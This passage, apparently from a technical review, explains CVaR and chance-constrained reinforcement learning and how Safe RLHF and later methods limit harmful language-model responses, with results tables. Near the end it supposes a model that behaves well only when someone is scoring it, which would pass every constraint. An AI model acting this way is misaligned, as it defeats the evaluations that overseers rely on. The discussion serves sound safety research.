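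One test used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering a hazardous area, with a cost limit of 15. A method that limited only the average cost met the limit, at 14.3, but its worst 10% of runs had an average cost of 141.8, compared with 56.5 for an agent with no safety constraint. The CVaR version reduced the average for the worst 10% to 14.3, but it also had a lower average return. The return was 0.97 for the unconstrained agent, 0.27 for the method that limited average cost, and −0.43 for the CVaR version. These figures come from 300 test runs over three training runs, so the worst 10% is only 30 runs.

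In *TRC*, Kim and Oh (2023) combined a CVaR constraint with a trust region, which limits how far one update may change the policy. They derived an upper bound on CVaR that holds approximately within that region. They report that TRC achieved 1.93 times the performance of other safe methods and satisfied the constraints in every experiment, across navigation tasks with several simulated robots and one real robot. TRC also relies on the normal distribution for its CVaR formula, as its off-policy successor, *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023), makes clear.

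The actual distribution of costs can be very far from normal. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, tested the normality assumption on their own trained policies. In one environment, a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance understated the probability of exceeding the limit by a factor of two million.

CVaR-CPO, published in 2025, drops the assumption and trains a neural network to predict the quantiles of the cost directly. It is on-policy, so each update needs fresh runs from the current policy. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, use learned quantiles off-policy, and adjust λ using the CVaR measured on recent episodes so that network errors don't affect λ. Their method had the lowest cost in 7 of 10 standard safety tasks. They also prove that the CVaR error is at most the typical quantile error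 divided by the square root of the tail's share of runs. The CVaR error can therefore be up to 4.5 times the quantile error for the worst 5% of runs, and up to 10 times for the worst 1%.

### Changing what the agent optimises

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep every run but count any return above a cap as equal to the cap. They prove that if the cap equals the VaR of the best CVaR policy, maximising the average capped return gives that policy. Improving a run that is already above the cap doesn't raise this average, so training focuses on the bad runs.

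In terms of costs, this is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with ν fixed. The benefit comes from the value of ν. In the robot example, an algorithm that tracks the current policy's VaR sets ν at 10, where the gradient vanishes. With ν held at 4, each bad run would exceed the threshold by 6, and making these runs rarer would immediately lower the objective.

The right cap is unknown in advance, so Mead and colleagues estimate it from the VaR of recent batches. They also set a minimum cap slightly above the result of a policy that does nothing, such as betting zero in a gambling game. They report consistently better results than the CVaR baselines they tested.

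Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, add the average of the tail quantiles to the objective as a second term. This average is mathematically equal to CVaR, but quantiles, unlike CVaR, can be learned step by step from every run. The extra term therefore provides a learning signal when the usual one is missing.

Luo and Delage compared the methods in a maze, a lunar-landing game and a pole-balancing task. In each, they added random rewards to one region, so that a risk-averse agent should avoid it. They trained each method ten times, using batches of 20 episodes, which leaves two to four episodes in the tail. The standard CVaR method failed to learn the maze at all. Return capping earned high returns there but did not settle on the safe path in every training run, even though they had given it the correct cap. Their own method settled on the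 safe path reliably, and in the lunar-landing game it was the only one to land on the safe side almost every time. They have no proof that the quantile update converges from an arbitrary starting point.

### Tight limits on the probability of failure

A chance constraint has its own version of the data problem: the rarer the violations, the fewer of them the agent sees. Tangri and Calliess replace the count of violations with Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, provided μ is below the limit β:

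P(J ≥ β) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (β − μ)²)

The mean must lie at least 7 standard deviations below the limit to guarantee a violation probability of at most 2%, whereas about 2 would be enough for a normal distribution. The constraint is therefore very cautious, but every run with a non-zero cost helps to estimate it. Tangri and Calliess show that the relative noise of this estimate stays bounded as the permitted probability shrinks, as long as most runs incur some cost. For violation counts and CVaR, the relative noise grows without bound.

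They tested each method in 30 training runs with a 2% limit on the violation probability. The table gives the average violation probability in the second half of training, the share of runs that kept it within the limit, and the average reward. The Lagrangian method is the most similar to Chow and colleagues' algorithm.

| Task | Cantelli bound | CVaR-CPO | CVaR with a Lagrange multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
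| Walking on a limited battery | 0.2%; 100% safe; reward 81 | 3.8%; 0% safe; reward 123 | 4.8%; 3% safe; reward 48 |
| Reaching a goal among hazards | 1.1%; 87% safe; reward 4.0 | 1.5%; 87% safe; reward 6.4 | 4.5%; 47% safe; reward 7.3 |
| Crossing an icy lake | 1.6%; 87% safe; reward 0.67 | 2.0%; 53% safe; reward 0.93 | 35.4%; 0% safe; reward 1.0 |

Since a cap on CVaR also caps VaR, the failures on the right come from estimation and optimisation. The Cantelli method is the safest overall but gives up reward. In the hazard task, CVaR-CPO was safe just as often and earned 60% more. In the first two tasks, the Cantelli policies never satisfied the Cantelli constraint, but they mostly stayed within 2% because the inequality is so conservative that even violating it left a margin.

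### On a real robot

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies the setting closest to the warehouse robot. Its agent combines the cost budget and learned VaR threshold of the 2018 paper with newer techniques, namely off-policy learning and a network that predicts cost quantiles. Training took 7,000 episodes.

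In a simulated arena with eight obstacles, the robot reached its goal in 98.3% of trials and collided in 1.7%. The best competing method, which constrained the average cost, succeeded in 90.0%. An adapted version of CVaR-CPO succeeded in only 76.0%, so a CVaR constraint does not guarantee good results. In 500 trials on a physical robot, the success rate fell to 90.0% and the collision rate rose to 8.0%.

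He and colleagues report success, collisions and average cost, but not the CVaR that the method is supposed to limit. The omission matters because they adjust λ using the VaR plus the average cost rather than the CVaR. Policy B from the first section, which costs 100 in 4% of runs, has a VaR of 1 and an average cost of 4.96. The sum, 5.96, is below their limit of 10, so λ would fall even though the policy's CVaR is 80.2.

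## What have safe reinforcement learning and AI safety taken from it?

Most researchers in safe reinforcement learning use a Lagrange multiplier, as Chow and colleagues did, but they apply it to the average cost. CVaR and chance constraints remain a specialist interest. The clearest borrowing in AI safety is in Safe RLHF, a method for training language models. The Safe RLHF paper credits its objective to the 2018 paper, but its training method likewise limits the average cost.

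### The field settles on average cost

In 2017 Achiam, Held and colleagues published Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an early method for deep networks. At each update, CPO looks for the best policy in a small region around the current one, subject to an estimate of the new policy's average cost. The aim is to stay near the limit throughout training, which the theorems of Chow and colleagues don't guarantee. Achiam and colleagues cite the 2015 preprint of the Chow paper as a primal-dual method, which updates the policy and the multiplier side by side. They also compared CPO with a primal-dual baseline called PDO, which keeps the multiplier but limits average cost instead of a risk measure. Researchers had been using multipliers on constrained MDPs long before either paper.

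Two years later Ray, Achiam and Amodei at OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. One of their baselines, PPO-Lagrangian, combines a multiplier on average cost with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that keeps each update small. PPO-Lagrangian is much simpler than CPO but kept to the cost limits better, and it became a standard baseline. OmniSafe, a newer toolkit from Peking University, includes CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and a version of PDO.

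Average cost is easy to estimate because every run contributes to it. But a method can keep average cost within its limit and still have runs with very high cost, as Yang and colleagues showed with a simulated robot.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues already discussed risk-sensitive criteria for safe exploration, the problem of learning by trial and error without causing a disaster. These criteria included optimising the worst case, keeping the probability of a very bad outcome small, and penalising variance. They singled out a risk-sensitive policy gradient algorithm by Tamar and colleagues, and noted that nobody had yet tested such methods with deep neural networks.

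### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses from a language model, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. A policy gradient method then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores higher. The language model is the policy, each word or word fragment is an action, and a complete response is a trajectory.

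A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harm, which can conflict. A detailed answer to someone who asks how to become a serial killer is more helpful than a refusal, in the narrow sense, but also much more harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore collected separate judgements of the two. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and they marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. One network learned a helpfulness score R from these data, and another learned a harm score C, which is meant to be positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

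Dai and colleagues then aim to maximise the average of R while keeping C ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response. They describe this scheme as "previously outlined in Chow et al. (2017)", but neither of the two problems in that paper has such a constraint. The two papers share the general form of optimising one quantity while limiting another. Because it is hard to guarantee that every possible response is safe, Dai and colleagues immediately replace their constraint with a limit on the average of C, and adjust a multiplier to enforce it.

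| Source | Constraint | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues | CVaR(J(θ)) ≤ β, or P(J(θ) ≥ β) ≤ 1 − α | The average of the worst runs, or the frequency of bad ones |
| Safe RLHF, as first stated | C ≤ 0 for every prompt and response | Every single response |
| Safe RLHF, as trained | E[C] + d ≤ 0 | The average response |

This replacement moves the constraint from one end of the CVaR scale to the other. As α approaches 1, CVaR approaches the cost of the single worst response, so a CVaR limit of zero becomes the constraint that Dai and colleagues first wrote down. At α = 0, CVaR is the average over all responses, which is what they trained with. The 2018 paper provides algorithms for everything in between. These algorithms would be simpler for a language model, because the harm score arrives once, at the end of the response, so the policy has no running cost budget to track.

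Dai and colleagues introduce the constant d in the table to control the probability of harmful responses. It makes the limit on the average stricter, but an average doesn't determine that probability.

The method still worked well. Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and ran three rounds of data collection and training. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human evaluators also found the final model considerably more helpful. The adjustable multiplier balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of the seven fixed weights tried on the harm score, which ranged from 0.01 to 100.

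It is hard to say how much of the drop came from the constraint, because from the second round on, researchers also attacked the model with new prompts and used their findings to train it. A tenth of the prompts from each attack phase went into the evaluation set. In one experiment, conventional training on a single combined preference, using the same first-round responses, improved harmlessness much less. This is evidence for keeping two separate scores, though not for any particular kind of constraint.

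### Safe responses that offset harmful ones

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) use a two-prompt example to argue against constraining the average harm score. If one response scores −10 and the other scores 5, the average is −2.5 and the model satisfies the constraint, although half of its responses are harmful. They call this "safety compensation". It happens because harm scores can be negative, so very safe responses cancel out dangerous ones. The warehouse robot has less of this problem because damage can't go below zero.

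The same thing happens in training. Peng and colleagues took a model whose average harm score was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint didn't make it safer, because the model already met the constraint.

Peng and colleagues' own method, RePO, goes back to constraining every response. It replaces each harm score C with max(C, 0), so that a safe response counts as zero however safe it is, and penalises the average of these values. The weight on this penalty can only rise, up to a cap. The penalty is the tail term of the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with the threshold ν fixed at 0, although they arrived at it another way and don't cite Chow and colleagues.

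| Starting model | Judge | Safe before | After Safe RLHF | After RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Harm model | 44.0% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Alpaca-7B | GPT-4 | 23.7% | 51.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Harm model | 41.6% | 76.7% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | GPT-4 | 22.0% | 45.9% | 68.6% |

RePO scores best with both judges. The harm model used in the table also supplied the training signal, so its figures are probably too favorable. GPT-4 still rated more than a quarter of RePO's responses unsafe, but it judged a different set of prompts, so the gap between the judges is only weak evidence of this.

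### A guarantee about the average

A trained model may also exceed its limit without anyone noticing, because its average harm score is estimated from a finite sample. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF. The method splits the prompts into two sets and trains on one, using a deliberately pessimistic version of the constraint to leave a margin. It then runs the trained model on the other set and computes an upper confidence bound on the average harm score. If the bound is above the limit, it returns no model. At the setting used in the paper, the method has at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose true average is above the limit, provided the sample average is close to normally distributed.

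In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. Thirty trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, which is just enough to support the 10% figure. A further test with Llama 3.2-3B used five increasingly strict limits, with a single run for each. HC-RLHF met all five, and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

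None of this controls the tail. Suppose a model scores −10 on half of the prompts and 5, a harmful score, on the other half. With 4,000 test prompts, as many as Chittepu and colleagues set aside, the upper bound on its average score would be about −2.35, so the model would pass a limit of zero even though half of its responses were harmful. Chittepu and colleagues, like Peng and colleagues, extend Safe RLHF without citing the 2018 paper.

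### Controlling the tail

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, compares whole distributions. Its method, RAD, sorts the harm scores of the new model and the starting model from lowest to highest and compares them rank by rank. If the new model's score is at least as low at every rank, its harm scores are smaller in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance, so its tail is at least as good. RAD adds up the gaps at the ranks where the new model is better and requires the total to reach a set amount, which was 10 in the experiments. Weighting the ranks changes how sensitive the total is to the tail, and one choice of weights corresponds to CVaR.

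Chittepu and colleagues note that this sum "does not by itself certify" dominance, because it leaves out the ranks where the new model is worse. Suppose the starting model always scores 0, and the new one scores −12 in 90% of its responses and 50 in the other 10%. The gaps add up to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which satisfies the constraint, even though the worst tenth of the responses became far more harmful. The new model's average is −5.8, so it would fail the average limit of −10 that they set for Safe RLHF in their comparison. With equal weights, RAD's constraint is therefore weaker than the one it replaces. Chittepu and colleagues say the omitted part typically shrinks towards zero as training converges. If so, the problem goes away in practice.

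In RAD's tests on Qwen2.5-3B, the harm model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's responses safe, compared with 92% for RAD with equal weights and 97% for RAD with CVaR weights on the worst 10%. The CVaR version had a higher average harm score than Safe RLHF but a lower CVaR, as one would expect from a tail constraint. It was also less helpful. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini preferred the CVaR version in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 24.9%, and called the rest ties. That difference is too small to distinguish from the variation between the three training runs. The RAD paper doesn't cite the 2018 paper either.

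Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, use CVaR itself, but as the objective, with one score and no separate limit. They adapted the gradual shift towards the worst cases from Greenberg and colleagues, so the connection to Chow and Ghavamzadeh is indirect, through that later paper. They trained GPT-2 and GPT-J to continue film reviews in a positive tone and online comments without toxicity. The risk-averse models did better than those trained with ordinary RLHF, with the largest gains on the most negative or toxic prompts. In one example, where the review began by calling a television film horrendous, cheap and boring, the ordinary model's continuation got a sentiment score of −2.84 and the risk-averse model's got 0.29. These models are old and small, though, and continuing a hostile review in a more positive tone is a very different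 task from refusing to help with a crime.

This approach needs a separate model for each level of risk aversion. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes the level as an input, so a medical service could use a more cautious setting than a fiction-writing tool. They use the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with a network that predicts the threshold ν for each prompt and risk level, and they update this network on the same principle as Algorithm 1. They cite the 2018 paper only as a background example of work on a fixed risk measure.

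One of their tests used Safe RLHF's harm model and a language model with 70 million parameters. The table gives the average safety score over the worst 20% of responses, a level at which the adjustable model had not been trained.

| Model | Average safety score, worst 20% |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −2.83 |
| Trained for the worst 90% | 5.57 |
| Trained for the worst 20% | 8.58 |
| Adjustable model | 8.54 |

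The flexibility therefore has almost no drawback here. But Liu and colleagues take the CVaR of the responses to each prompt and then average over prompts, so a model can again make up for terrible responses to a few prompts by being very safe on most others, even in its worst responses. The constraint of Chow and colleagues uses a single distribution over all runs, and the responses to those few prompts would fill its tail.

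None of these methods sets a fixed limit on the CVaR of a separate harm score, as Chow and colleagues' first problem requires. RAD with CVaR weights comes closest, but it measures improvement over the starting model, so its limit is lenient when the starting model is bad.

### What a risk constraint can do for alignment

A risk constraint limits only the harms that the cost function measures. The harm model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.83% of test responses correctly. If it scores a harmful response as safe, that response never enters the tail, whatever the value of α. Similarly, a robot whose constraint cost counts only damage to shelves could satisfy any CVaR limit while running into people. Concentrating on the tail may add another problem, since some responses are there only because the harm model overrates their harm. Liu and colleagues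 acknowledge that training against a learned score can produce superficial improvements, and recommend having human evaluators check the worst responses.

Harms also count only in proportion to how often they occur in training. Suppose one run in 10,000 ends in a response with a harm score of 1,000. With α = 0.95, that response adds at most 0.0001 × 1,000/0.05 = 2 to the CVaR, and most training batches won't contain it. After release, anyone who wants that response can send the prompt that produces it as often as they like. Chittepu and colleagues state that HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes users' prompts follow the same distribution as the training prompts. Adding attack prompts, as Dai and colleagues did, helps against attacks that somebody has thought of. A model that behaved well only when someone was scoring it would also satisfy every constraint in this section.

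Someone has to choose α, and Liu and colleagues found no generally accepted procedure for doing so in any field that uses CVaR. They also warn that an adjustable risk level lets people reduce caution, and suggest restricting users to a range the operator has tested.

These are good reasons not to rely on a risk constraint alone, but they aren't reasons to prefer a limit on the average. That limit depends on the same harm score and prompts, and it also lets safe responses offset harmful ones. People outside the laboratory can also understand and argue about a limit on frequency. A regulator can understand "at most one harmful response in a thousand" but not a weight of 2 on the harm score.

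Outsiders could also test such a limit. If a model gave no harmful response to 4,000 held-out prompts, they could be 95% confident that its rate of harmful responses to similar prompts was below about 0.075%. This would combine the chance constraint of Chow and colleagues with the held-out test from HC-RLHF. The test would need only a yes-or-no judgement on each response, which people can make without a harm model.

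The original formulation may fit AI agents better than chatbots. Safe RLHF covers single-turn conversations, in which each response gets one score. An agent that edits files or spends money over hundreds of steps builds up a total cost, as the warehouse robot does, so the running cost budget would be useful again. Software can also count deleted files or dollars spent without a learned model to score them.
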